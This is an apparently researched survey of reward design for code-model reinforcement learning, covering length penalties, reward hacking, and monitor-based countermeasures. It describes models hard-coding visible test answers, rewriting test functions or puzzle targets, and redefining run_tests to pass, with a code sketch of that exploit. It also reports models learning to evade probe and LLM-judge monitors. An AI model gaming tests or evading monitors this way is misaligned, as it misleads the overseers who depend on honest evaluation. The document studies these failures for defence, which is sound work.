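| full reward | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 |

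Adding recall to the test reward cut the mean edit from 13.8 to 3.8 lines and gave the highest pass rate, even though recall does not penalize extra lines. This is likely because a wholesale rewrite does not match the reference repair, so it gets no credit for fixing the fault. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from checking that the edit repairs the right place, and only a little from penalizing long edits.

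Training can also directly teach a model to avoid unnecessary changes. Zhan and colleagues added 1,055 bug-free programs to the training data and rewarded the model for passing their tests with few changes. The 4B model then left 73.7 per cent of new bug-free programs unchanged, but it repaired only 50.6 per cent of the buggy ones.

PreciseCoder needs a reference repair for every training task, and checking the edits adds 5 to 7 per cent to the training time. Training with it also lengthened the 4B model's reasoning from an average of 2,535 tokens to the limit of 4,096, while training with tests alone lengthened it to 3,617.

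### Charging for lines, tokens and turns

A simpler approach is to subtract a penalty for larger edits from the test reward. Zhu, Lim and Kan measure how many tokens a repair changes, as a share of the program's length, and subtract the same figure for the reference repair to get the excess. A correct repair earns 0.1 minus the excess, and a failed one earns −0.2, so a correct repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a failed one. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged an excess of 0.299 at its high reasoning setting.

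This harsh rule still worked in their experiment. On kinds of bug that did not appear in training, a 4B model passed 78.2 per cent of tasks with the penalty and 73.5 per cent without it, and its average excess was 0.050 rather than 0.189. Zhu, Lim and Kan had inserted the bugs themselves, so a small repair always existed, but real bugs may have several good repairs of different sizes. Even in their benchmark, about 18 per cent of the clear cases in an audit of 100 repairs with a large excess were judged to be valid alternatives.

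Ke and colleagues compare the correct repairs in a group with one another, so their reward needs no reference repair. It deducts between 0 and β from each correct repair, with larger deductions for larger edits. The deduction applies only when enough of the group passes, 80 per cent in their best setting. With β = 0.05, a correct repair always earns a higher reward than a failed one. Raising β to 0.25 lowered the pass rate on Python from 91.2 to 88.8 per cent. Zhan and colleagues tried the method with β = 0.05 and compared it with training on a reward based on tests alone. Its pass rate was 1.8 points lower at 4B, 4.6 points lower at 9B and 1.0 point higher at 27B.

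Other penalties are based on token counts. CURE's length rule, described in the previous section, scores responses using the median and the longest length among the good tests. If a group contains only one good test, the two are equal, so every response scores 0 and the model learns nothing from its only success. After assigning the rewards, CURE also cuts responses to their first 8,000 tokens for training.

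*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) applies a token penalty to each turn of a coding agent, where a turn is one response and the result of the action it requests. The penalty reaches 0.5 for responses over 2,048 tokens, and a failed action adds another 0.5, but the training program caps the total at 0.25 per turn. A turn with a long response and a failed action therefore receives no larger penalty than a turn with only a long response. The agent might also avoid some of the penalty by splitting a long response across two turns.

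Penalties can also depend on the number of turns an agent takes. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains one agent to write a test for a reported bug and another to repair it. A test that fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference repair earns 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, depending on how well it separates correct patches from wrong ones. A rollout that takes over eight turns more than the shortest one at the same reward level gets half its reward, however many more turns it takes. A test at the top level that incurs this penalty earns 0.5, the same as an unpenalized test at the middle level and still more than a failure.

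The repair agent in ExecCritic has a milder incentive to be quick. It receives a reward of 1.5 for a correct patch on the first attempt and 1.0 for one corrected after seeing a test result. Without the first-attempt bonus, the share of bugs fixed on the first attempt fell from 68.3 to 66.4 per cent, and the final share fixed fell from 72.6 to 71.4 per cent.

### When giving up earns more than trying

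A length penalty backfires if it costs more than the agent can expect to gain by continuing. Suppose a solved task earns 1 and every turn costs c, whether or not the agent succeeds. The agent can work for L turns with a chance p of success, or stop after one turn. Working is better only if:

```
p − cL > −c,   that is,   p > c × (L − 1)
```

With a penalty of 0.01 per turn and a task that takes 21 turns, an agent earns more reward on average by giving up if its chance of success is below 20 per cent. The penalty therefore discourages work on hard tasks, where the agent has the most to learn.

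Penalizing only successful rollouts solves this problem. Working then earns an average reward of p × (1 − cL), which is positive as long as the penalty stays below the full reward, while giving up earns 0. ExecCritic's turn rule and Ke and colleagues' penalty both have this property. Zhu, Lim and Kan also penalize only correct repairs, but their penalty can exceed the 0.3 difference in reward between a correct repair and a failure.

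GRPO makes a per-turn penalty on failed rollouts more harmful. Suppose all eight rollouts fail, seven after 21 turns and one that gives up after one. With a penalty of 0.01 per turn, their rewards are −0.21 and −0.01, so the early exit gets an advantage of +2.65 and each longer attempt gets −0.38. These advantages would be the same for any penalty size, so even a tiny penalty trains the model to stop early on a task it never solves.

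Many training programs skip groups of rollouts whose rewards are all equal, as Tao and colleagues do. This normally removes tasks on which every rollout fails. A length penalty on failed rollouts would make their rewards differ and bring those tasks back into training, but the model could learn only about length from them.

### When every rollout reaches the limit

A length penalty scores all rollouts equally if they have the same length. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was the negative of the difference between the summary's length and 20 characters. Early in training, the model began to fill its limit of 256 tokens with random numbers. All eight outputs in a group then had the same length and the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped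 improving. Only the KL penalty still had an effect, and it pulled the model back towards its starting point without restoring the short summaries.

An output of 256 characters earns −236, far below the reward for a short summary, so this was not reward hacking in the sense used here, despite the title. Training had collapsed into a state that earned a low reward, and the reward could no longer correct it.

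A coding run would stall in the same way if every rollout ran out of tokens before finishing its program, because all would fail the tests and incur the same penalty. Skipping groups with equal rewards saves computing time, but it cannot restart learning once every group is skipped.

PreciseCoder's training avoids the problem by limiting the reasoning separately from the answer. After training, the 9B model used its full 4,096-token reasoning budget on nearly every held-out task. The program then ended the reasoning and left about 2,000 tokens for the repaired code, so the test results could still differ. A penalty on reasoning length would have barely distinguished between attempts, because almost all of them used the same amount.

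### Whether length penalties discourage hard-coding

A penalty on program length discourages hard-coding only if a table of expected answers is longer than the algorithm. Let A be the length of the algorithm, h the fixed part of the table and e the length of one entry. The table is shorter as long as:

```
number of entries < (A − h) / e
```

For the leap-year function, the full rule takes 61 characters. A line such as `return year in (2024, 2028)` takes 15 characters plus 6 for each year listed, so it is shorter than the rule if the tests include no more than seven leap years. Non-leap years in the tests need no entry, because the function returns False for any year not listed.

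The longer a function is, the more tests a table of hard-coded answers can cover while staying shorter than the function. The functions in Zhu, Lim and Kan's benchmark average 10.4 lines. At one line per test, such as `if x == 3: return 7`, a table would be shorter than the average function for up to ten tests, and the function that GPT-5.4 rewrote had only five tests. A model could also put the whole table on one line, so a penalty that counts lines might not discourage hard-coding however many tests there are. Large inputs make a table harder to keep short, since an entry for a list of a thousand numbers is longer than a typical sorting function.

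A penalty on edits is usually a better deterrent because hard-coding then has to be shorter than a small repair, rather than a whole algorithm, to be penalized less. Half of the reference repairs in that benchmark change a single token, so even one special case would be longer. But the advantage disappears when the correct repair is large. Suppose the buggy function is `return year % 4 == 0` and it fails a test on 1900. The full leap-year repair adds 14 tokens, while `and year != 1900` adds four. Adding a special case for each failing century year is therefore shorter than the full repair for up to three such years.

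PreciseCoder's reward would give both repairs a score of 1 if 1900 were the only century year in the tests, because each changes one line and passes. The check on individual edits runs the same tests as the rest of the reward, so it has the same gaps. Zhan and colleagues did not show the model the tests, which makes this kind of hard-coding much more difficult regardless of the edit score.

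## Hard-coded answers in small models

Many training tasks, unlike the repair tasks in PreciseCoder, show the model some of their tests, often as worked examples in the problem statement. The model can then hard-code the expected outputs instead of computing them. Three studies, mostly of models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, reached different conclusions about how readily training produces hard-coding and similar tricks.

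### What a lookup table earns

Suppose a problem has ten tests and the prompt shows four of them. A lookup table returns the right answers for those four inputs and arbitrary answers for all others.

| Program | Shown tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Share-of-tests reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup table | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| honest attempt, half right | 2 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
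| the same attempt with the table in front | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| correct program | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 |

The table treats the arbitrary answer as always wrong, but for a function such as `is_leap`, a default of False would also pass some hidden tests.

When the reward is the share of tests passed, a program that only looks up hard-coded answers to the shown tests scores lower than a decent honest attempt. It still raises the reward when the model has nothing better, and if the other seven rollouts in a group of eight fail every test, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as it would a full solution. Adding the lookup table before an honest attempt never lowers the reward, and raises it whenever the attempt gets a shown test wrong.

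An all-or-nothing reward removes nearly all of this incentive, provided some tests are hidden. If the prompt shows all ten tests, the table earns a reward of 1 under either rule.

### Sixty hacks among 700 answers

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters for programming contests, using problems, solutions and tests written by other models. After reinforcement learning, the researchers read 700 answers to 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, and found a hacking pattern in 60. In 56 of these, the program hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs. The other four printed a constant or a similarly empty guess. All but one of the 60 failed the hidden tests. The one that passed contained a correct general algorithm alongside leftover hard-coded samples.

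Hard-coding therefore did almost nothing for the benchmark score. It was something the model did when it failed, and the 59 make up 44 per cent of the 134 failing answers. (The count of failures is odd, though. It implies that 81 per cent of the answers passed, while the best X-Coder model scores 63.4 per cent on the same version of the benchmark. At that rate the hacks would be nearer a quarter of the failures.)

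The benchmark gave these programs nothing, but training may have been more generous. Its reward was:

```
no code, or code that does not compile:   −2
code compiles but passes no test:          0
otherwise:                                 5 × (tests passed / all tests)
```

A table of hard-coded answers that passes four of ten tests earns 2 points. If the samples in the problem statement are not among the training tests and the table passes nothing, it earns 0, which is 2 more than an answer without a working program. A model about to run out of tokens therefore scores higher by writing anything that compiles, and the sample answers are the easiest to hard-code. Wu and colleagues print one failure in which the model abandons its reasoning near the token limit and offers a solution "for the sample".

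Wu and colleagues write that exploitation emerges in the later stages of reinforcement learning, but their count covers only the finished model, on benchmark problems. Without the same count for the model before reinforcement learning, it is unclear whether training raised the rate to 8.6 per cent, lowered it or left it unchanged.

### A puzzle with an editable test

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment where a program can compute the true reward exactly. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. The model receives two files and must return both.

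```python
# solution.py
numbers = [6, 83, 96, 10]; target = 57; expr = None

# test.py
def verify_solution(numbers, target, expr):
    ...   # checks that expr uses the numbers and equals the target
```

The proxy reward is 1 if the returned solution passes the returned test. The true reward, which is not used in training, is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 counts as a hack.

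On this puzzle, one trained model rewrote the test function so that it always returned True. Another changed the target to 175, which it could reach as 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Both had stopped looking for a real solution, although one exists (83 − 96/6 − 10). Tampering with the task's files in this way is different from hard-coding an answer and takes even less work. The model must write out both files anyway, so it only has to change one line, and according to the prompt, only passing the test earns a reward.

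Khalifa and colleagues first applied GRPO to eight models directly. Two learned to hack and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then tested whether example answers could push those six towards hacking. They had OpenAI's o4-mini attempt about 16,000 puzzles and kept the 15,599 answers that passed the returned test. About 1.2 per cent of these were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated, without being asked to, when it could not find a solution. The researchers trained the models to imitate all of the answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then applied the same reinforcement learning.

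| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | After demonstrations with 1.2% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | hacks in about 60% of answers | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | learned to hack | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | did not | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | did not | peak of 80–90% during training |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B | did not | under 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | did not | no sustained hacking |
| Llama-3.1-8B | did not | near zero |

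The hacking rate was still near zero after fine-tuning alone, then rose within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. As hacking increased in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, their true reward fell, so hacking replaced genuine solutions that the models had been able to find.

A control run suggests that the hacks in o4-mini's demonstrations, rather than other effects of imitating it, led the models to hack. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B almost never hacked and reached a true reward of about 0.78, the highest in any of their runs with that model. The demonstrations also determined which hack the model used. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always overwrote the test function, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no demonstrations, always changed the target.

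Another experiment fixed the number of demonstrations at 2,000 and varied the share that were hacks. The figures are the approximate levels at which the hacking rate settled.

| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | 5% hacks | 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | none | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60% | 19% | 45–52% |

The share of hacks in the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than their number. For Llama-3.2-3B, 100 hacks among 2,000 answers led to far more hacking than 190 among 15,599. Qwen2.5-3B hacked less after fine-tuning with 5 per cent hacks than with no fine-tuning, presumably because the other 95 per cent showed it how to solve the puzzle. For a model that finds the hack unaided, demonstrations that include some hacks may therefore be better than none, although they are worse than clean ones.

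### From the puzzle to ordinary programming

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models problems from HumanEval, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. A language model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each solution copied values from the visible tests or returned constants chosen to pass them. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks was:

| Model | Before training | After the puzzle training |
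|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |

Qwen3-8B was at 3 per cent after fine-tuning and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from the programming practice website LeetCode, the three models ended between 10 and 14 per cent.

Here the models did hard-code answers. In one task, they had to write `sum_squares`, a function that squares or cubes only the entries at certain positions in a list and then adds everything up. Qwen3-8B's program returned 6 for `[1, 2, 3]`, 14 for the other visible test and 0 for everything else. When asked for a function to find a number's largest proper divisor, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one that returned 1, which is right for the two primes in the visible tests, and added a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass.

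Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards, not one technique. The large rise supports some kind of transfer, but the measure cannot show what transferred. Both of the judge's criteria describe hard-coding, so it would not have counted attempts to rewrite the tests. The rate is also a share of passing solutions, so it would rise if training on puzzles made honest solutions rarer. The HumanEval prompt shares the training prompt's two-file format and its statement that only passing the test counts, so the models may behave better on tasks that look different. Agreement between the judge and human readers was moderate to substantial.

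### Twenty-six ways to cheat

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a testbed called djinn. It has about 750 coding problems, 26 kinds of exploitable grader and one secure grader. The difference between the rewards from the exploitable and secure graders gives an estimate of hacking. Some exploits are trivial, such as inserting a particular string as a comment. A difficult one relies on a grader that computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the submitted code. The code can change those inputs to ones with known answers. Each problem description contains a hint, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message.

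During reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. This held across different numbers of attempts, mixes of exploits and training settings. In the run that EleutherAI shows, the gap between the graders grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Much of that gap came from honest but buggy programs that passed the thin tests in some exploitable graders, rather than from hacking.

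The group then turned to supervised fine-tuning, with 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, and tested the models on the other 13 kinds.

| Model | Prompt asks for exploits | Prompt does not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |

The two models were equally able to find new exploits, but only GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, often used them unasked. This difference was found with fine-tuning, so it is not direct evidence about reinforcement learning, which the group had tried only on Qwen. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov later used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS 120B and another large model, Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of hackable coding tasks. Both models reliably learned to hack and also hacked tasks with a different structure. The paper also cites runs by the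 UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-OSS and Olmo-3 hacked consistently, including a version of Olmo-3 with only seven billion parameters. So small models can learn to hack under reinforcement learning, and the slow progress on djinn is not a general rule.

### Why the results differ

Qwen3-8B was used in both Countdown-Code and the djinn runs, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the contrast. With reinforcement learning alone, it rarely or never hacked in either. After fine-tuning on demonstrations that included 190 hacks, it hacked most of the Countdown-Code puzzles.

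A trick too rare to notice at the start may still be common enough for training to reinforce. With 32 puzzles per step and eight rollouts for each, 100 steps of Countdown-Code produce 25,600 rollouts, so a trick used once in a thousand attempts would appear about 26 times. o4-mini also cheated when it was stuck, so models trained on its demonstrations would tend to cheat on puzzles they could not solve. Passing rollouts are rare on those puzzles, so each one gets a large advantage.

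The environments also differ in how easy the exploits are and how widely they work. In Countdown-Code, one edit passes every puzzle, so each success makes the model more likely to try the same edit on the next one. In djinn, an exploit works only where the grader has that particular flaw, and the model has to work out the flaw from a hint. Each kind of flaw appears in about 29 problems if they are spread evenly. Reinforcing one exploit makes the other 25 little more likely unless the model learns to look for flaws in general. Copying sample answers, as in X-Coder, is easy on any problem that prints them, but it earns at most part of the reward.

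On this account, the hacking rate below 5 per cent for the fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B is not very reassuring, because the models that hacked most in Countdown-Code also had rates near zero after fine-tuning, and EleutherAI's experiment stopped before reinforcement learning. The account does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B, which saw the same hacked demonstrations as the others, never began hacking. Khalifa and colleagues suggest differences in earlier training but did not test the idea.

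### More tests, stricter scoring, cleaner demonstrations

Adding hidden tests lowers the reward for a lookup table of the visible answers. If the model sees four tests, raising the total from ten to 100 cuts the table's share-of-tests reward from 0.4 to 0.04. This is enough to discourage hard-coding when honest attempts pass a fair number of tests. But if every honest attempt fails all the tests, GRPO reinforces a table that scores 0.04 as strongly as one that scores 0.4.

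In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems, once with about three tests per problem and once with about 105 different ones. The small suites gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but the two trained versions differed by only 0.20 points on new problems. Wrong programs passed the small suites from the first steps, their share did not grow in 400 steps, and a scan found no signs of hacking. Untrained models already made the same mistakes. The extra tests corrected the measurement, but there was no spreading exploit for them to stop. Zhang could confirm errors in only about half of the programs that the extra tests rejected. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, unstated conventions or time limits.

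All-or-nothing scoring is a more direct defence against the lookup table. DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Agentica team and Together AI, earned a reward only when its code passed every sampled test. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this keeps the model from learning to print memorised answers to public tests. That is true only if the sample includes non-public tests. The Decoder reports that every problem had at least five tests.

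An all-or-nothing reward needs accurate tests, because a single wrong expected output denies a correct program its whole reward. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who built DeepCoder, therefore dropped problems whose official solution failed any test. X-Coder had no official solutions, so it set the expected outputs by majority vote among model-written programs. On a set of real problems, about 5 per cent of the outputs chosen this way were wrong. If such errors were independent, 42 per cent of problems with ten tests would contain at least one. The errors probably cluster, since a human check of 150 of X-Coder's own problems found a label error rate of 12.7 per cent, but even that rate would deny many correct programs their reward. Wu and colleagues instead based the reward on the share of tests passed, mainly because this gives the model more to learn from and speeds up training.

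A simple compromise is to count only the hidden tests. In the ten-test example, the lookup table would then earn 0, and the half-right program would earn 0.5 with or without a table in front.

Neither measure would have helped in Countdown-Code, where the proxy reward was already all-or-nothing and the model could rewrite any test it was given. Removing the hacked demonstrations did work. This takes one pass over a fixed set of answers, but it needs a check that hacked answers cannot pass. That check is trivial for an arithmetic puzzle, but for ordinary code it usually means hidden tests, which don't cover every case. Filtering also doesn't stop models from finding the hack themselves, as two of the eight did.

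Khalifa and colleagues propose penalizing hacks during training. They tested this on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B by giving hacks a reward of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 instead of 1. All three versions brought hacking below 20 per cent while the true reward kept improving. Instructing the model not to edit the test reduced hacking faster, but the true reward then dropped to about 40 per cent with a mild instruction and to zero with a strict one. The penalty works where the model produces both hacks and honest solutions. On puzzles that the model never solves honestly, the size of the penalty should make no difference, because a group of hacks and failures has the same advantages whether a hack earns 0.75 or 0.25.

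In Countdown-Code, comparing the files before and after the model's attempt is enough to detect a hack. This comparison can't detect a hard-coded answer, because the answer is in the file that the model is supposed to write. The penalty on tampering still reduced hard-coding on HumanEval, from 38 to 15 per cent in the model most prone to hacking on the puzzle.

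## A small model that replaces the test function

In Countdown-Code, the model received the test file and could edit it. A model can also tamper with tests it never sees if its code runs in the same program as the tests. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, study this flaw with Qwen3-4B and compare ways to keep the model from exploiting it. Their first experiments, published in 2025, used three runs of 200 GRPO steps per method, and the 2026 experiments use ten runs of 400 steps.

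### A function that the answer can redefine

The training tasks are 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, which the untrained model solves in about 20 per cent of attempts. The model answers without reasoning first, and each GRPO step uses 16 problems with 16 rollouts per problem. An answer receives a reward of 0.5 if it is valid Python and another 3 if it passes every test. According to the prompt, the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()".

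Here is the loophole in schematic form, with the leap-year task in place of a LeetCode problem:

```python
# 1. The grader defines its tests.
def run_tests():
    assert Solution().is_leap(2024) == True
    assert Solution().is_leap(1900) == False

# 2. The model's answer runs in the same program.
class Solution:
    def is_leap(self, year):
        return True

def run_tests():
    pass

# 3. The grader calls the function.
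run_tests()
```

Python keeps only the latest definition of a name, so the last line calls the model's empty function. No assertion fails, and the wrong answer earns a reward of 3.5. Other replacements printed results without checking them, tested only the examples in the problem statement, or used a custom `assertEqual` that never raised an error.

To classify an answer, the researchers also ran the official tests where the model could not replace them.

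| Defines `run_tests` | Passes its own version | Passes the official tests | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | – | yes | correct |
| no | – | no | incorrect |
| yes | yes | no | reward hacking |
| yes | no | no | attempted hack |
| yes | yes | yes | correct, with attempted hack |

Before training, 0.09 per cent of answers were hacks or attempted hacks, a rate that would produce about one every four training steps. In every unprotected run of 2025, hacks outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, 79 per cent of answers to new problems were hacks, and another 14 per cent were correct but also replaced the test function.

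If one rollout in a group of 16 hacks and the rest fail, its advantage is +3.87. The same few lines of code work as a hack on every problem. A correct answer that also replaces the test function earns the same reward as any other correct answer, so nothing discourages the replacement in that case. Once the model replaces the function every time, correctness no longer affects the reward. Towards the end of some runs, the model shifted from correct answers with a replaced test function to hacks without a correct answer.

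The prompt is ambiguous, since a model could read it as a request to supply `run_tests`. When the researchers added that the function checks test cases with assertions and raises an error on failure, the hacking rate was only about 21 per cent, though they tried this in a single run. Misunderstanding may therefore have led to some of the first hacks. The behaviour still meets the criterion in the first section, since an empty test function earns a reward only because of how the grader works.

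### Penalizing hacks and screening them out

The two main countermeasures, a penalty and screening, both need a monitor, which is a program that flags suspected hacks. The penalty subtracts 3 from the reward of a flagged rollout, so a detected hack earns 0.5, the same as an honest failure. Screening excludes flagged rollouts from the group's mean and standard deviation and from the update, so training neither encourages nor discourages them.

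In 2025 the researchers first used the true categories as the monitor. The hacking rate stayed at about 0 per cent with the penalty and 0.9 per cent with screening. The models trained with these countermeasures also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. The researchers did not expect this and could not explain it. They suggested, as one possibility, that a model may try to define test functions even when doing so earns nothing, and that the countermeasures suppress this too.

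Screening did worse in the longer experiments. Wong and colleagues found that hacking emerged in four of ten runs even though screening removed every hack from the update. The monitor flagged only answers in the "reward hacking" category. A correct answer that also replaced the test function stayed in the update and earned a reward of 3.5, so training made replacement more common. On problems the model could not solve, the same replacement produced hacks, but screening removed them, so they could not make replacement less common. Under the penalty, a hack has a negative advantage whenever another rollout solves the problem.

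A text search that flagged every answer defining `run_tests` would probably have closed this gap, but it would also have discarded some correct answers.

### Monitors that make mistakes

True labels are rarely available during training, so the 2025 experiments also tested three imperfect monitors. The first used the true labels with some flipped at random, making it 90 or 70 per cent accurate. The second was a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, which the researchers trained on answers from models that had already learned to exploit similar loopholes. The third was a language-model judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, with a prompt that listed ways to cheat, including replacing the evaluation function.

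| Monitor | Hacking with penalty | Hacking with screening | Performance on problems without the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| true labels | about 0% | 0.9% | above training without the loophole |
| labels with random errors | 15% on average at 90% accuracy; one of three runs hacked | more than with penalty | fell with accuracy, more so with penalty |
| probe | 0%; no run hacked | one of three runs hacked | above the judge |
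| judge | reduced | two of three runs hacked | well below true labels and probe |

Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or 40 to 60 per cent, so the average of 15 per cent is probably not close to the result of any of the three runs behind it. With so few runs, the ranking of the monitors is uncertain.

The probe was only about 80 per cent accurate during training, but it prevented hacking more reliably than labels that were 90 per cent accurate. It may also have flagged the steps leading up to a hack, while the true labels marked only complete hacks.

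Screening's one advantage was that, at the same monitor accuracy, models trained with it solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with the penalty. A false alarm under screening only removes an honest answer from the update, whereas under the penalty it trains the model to avoid what it did in that answer. But frequent false alarms make screening dangerous because they leave few honest rollouts in the batch. In one run, the probe screened out more than half of the rollouts, and the hacks it missed then dominated the updates.

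### How large the penalty must be

Let s be the chance that honest work passes the tests, m the share of hacks the monitor misses, f the share of honest answers it flags by mistake, and P the penalty. The expected rewards are:

```
hacking:       3.5 − (1 − m) × P
honest work:   0.5 + 3s − f × P

honest work pays better when   P > 3 × (1 − s) / (1 − m − f)
```

Suppose the monitor misses 10 per cent of hacks and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest attempts, and the penalty is 3. Wong and colleagues put the average solve rate at about 35 per cent when hacking starts. The expected reward is then 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.80 for hacking and 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25 for honest work. Honest work has the higher expected reward as long as the penalty is above 1.95/0.8 = 2.44.

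The same calculation works for the other monitors. The error rates for the last two are the ones Wong and colleagues measured, before training, for the judge and probe in their 2026 experiments.

| Monitor | Misses | False alarms | Hacking earns | Honest work earns | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true labels | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.55 | 1.95 |
| 90% accurate labels | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.44 |
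| 70% accurate labels | 30% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 4.88 |
| judge (Qwen3 235B) | 32.7% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 | 3.06 |
| probe (trained on deception) | 49% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 | 4.71 |

If misses and false alarms add up to 100 per cent, as they do when the monitor guesses, no penalty is large enough.

GRPO compares rollouts on the same problem, so the required penalty depends on the model's solve rate for that problem. With the 90 per cent accurate monitor, the required penalty is 2.44 at the average solve rate, 3 on a problem that the model solves 20 per cent of the time, and 3.75 on one that it never solves. A penalty of 3 therefore still reinforces hacking on problems that the model solves less than 20 per cent of the time. This fits the 2025 run that failed with 90 per cent accurate labels. Hacks in that run came to earn 0.8 on average, while most honest failures earned 0.5. The researchers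 calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the hacks' average to −0.1.

By the same reasoning, easier training problems should reduce hacking, because honest attempts earn more reward on them. In the 2026 experiments, the model hacked in every unmonitored run on the standard problems, but in only 60 per cent of unmonitored runs on an easier set that the untrained model solved 49 per cent of the time. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made little difference, so the easier problems did not just delay hacking.

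A larger penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. At P = 4, a correct answer flagged by mistake receives a reward of −0.5, less than an unflagged wrong answer. When Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and scaled it with the probe's score, the model stopped solving problems in 40 per cent of runs and wrote trivial code, such as a function that returned its own input. This code earned almost no reward for correctness, but the probe did not flag it, so the model avoided the penalty.

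### Errors that the model can learn to exploit

The probe in the 2026 experiments was trained on general examples of deception and flattery, not on this hack, and the judge's prompt described cheating without mentioning the loophole. This is closer to the situation of a developer who does not know which loophole the model will find. With a penalty of 3, the model still hacked in most runs. Coding performance ended slightly above the untrained model's with the judge and slightly below it with the probe.

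The table suggests that the penalty was too small for both monitors even before the model adapted to them. Labels with 70 per cent accuracy and random errors need a larger penalty than either monitor, but Wong and colleagues found that they matched or beat both at suppressing hacking. The formula leaves out an advantage of these labels, which is that the model can't make a random error more likely by writing a hack differently, whereas a real monitor repeatedly misses some kinds of hack and training reinforces those. Zhang similarly observes that test suites accept the same wrong programs every time instead of erring at random.

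Hacks looked more innocent in runs monitored by the judge. The share with a written explanation after the code rose from 5 per cent in unmonitored runs to 29 per cent in monitored ones, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5 to 21 per cent. The judge was less accurate on hacks with either feature, but the correlation was tiny (about −0.03), so neither feature alone explains much of the evasion. Three other judges, which the model had never trained against, also became less accurate on the same answers.

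The model got past the probe in two stages. It first produced hacks that the probe already tended to miss. Later its activations shifted, so the probe gave the same text a lower score than it would have on the original model. The reward alone caused this shift, without direct optimisation against the probe's internals.

A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work once a model is trained against it. The judges Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 started with nearly the same accuracy, 85.7 and 85.2 per cent. But the model trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 per cent of the test problems, while the one trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7 per cent.

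A model can also come to evade the probe in a run that looks successful. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never started hacking, but its activations drifted until the probe stopped raising false alarms. The probe's detection rate on a fixed set of known hacks fell from 89 to 48 per cent, so if the model had started hacking later, the probe would have missed about half of the hacks.

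A probe trained on this hack suppressed it in 2026, as a similar probe had in 2025. But the developer needs several runs in which the model has already learned to hack to train such a probe. By then, the developer can just read the model's answers, find the loophole and fix it.

### Asking for the hack during training

Inoculation prompting lets the model hack during training. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the hack, then removes it when training is over. The developer hopes the model will learn to hack when instructed to, and that its behaviour without the instruction will change little. Because the instruction already makes hacking likely, training puts less pressure on the model to develop a general tendency to hack.

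In the 2025 experiments, the researchers tried several instructions. One told the model that its sole objective was to pass the evaluation tests. Another described the loophole and told the model it would get full marks for a replacement function that raises no errors. As intended, the model hacked during training in all but one run. Once the researchers removed the instruction, hacking rates were low in some runs, but in others the model had learned the hack almost completely.

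Combining these two instructions gave the best protection but also reduced coding performance the most. Performance likely fell because the model learns nothing about solving the problem from a group in which all 16 rollouts hack. The combined instruction also requires the developer to know the loophole. Anthropic has used inoculation in production training for a different purpose, to keep a model that learns to hack from misbehaving in other ways.

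### Repairing the grader

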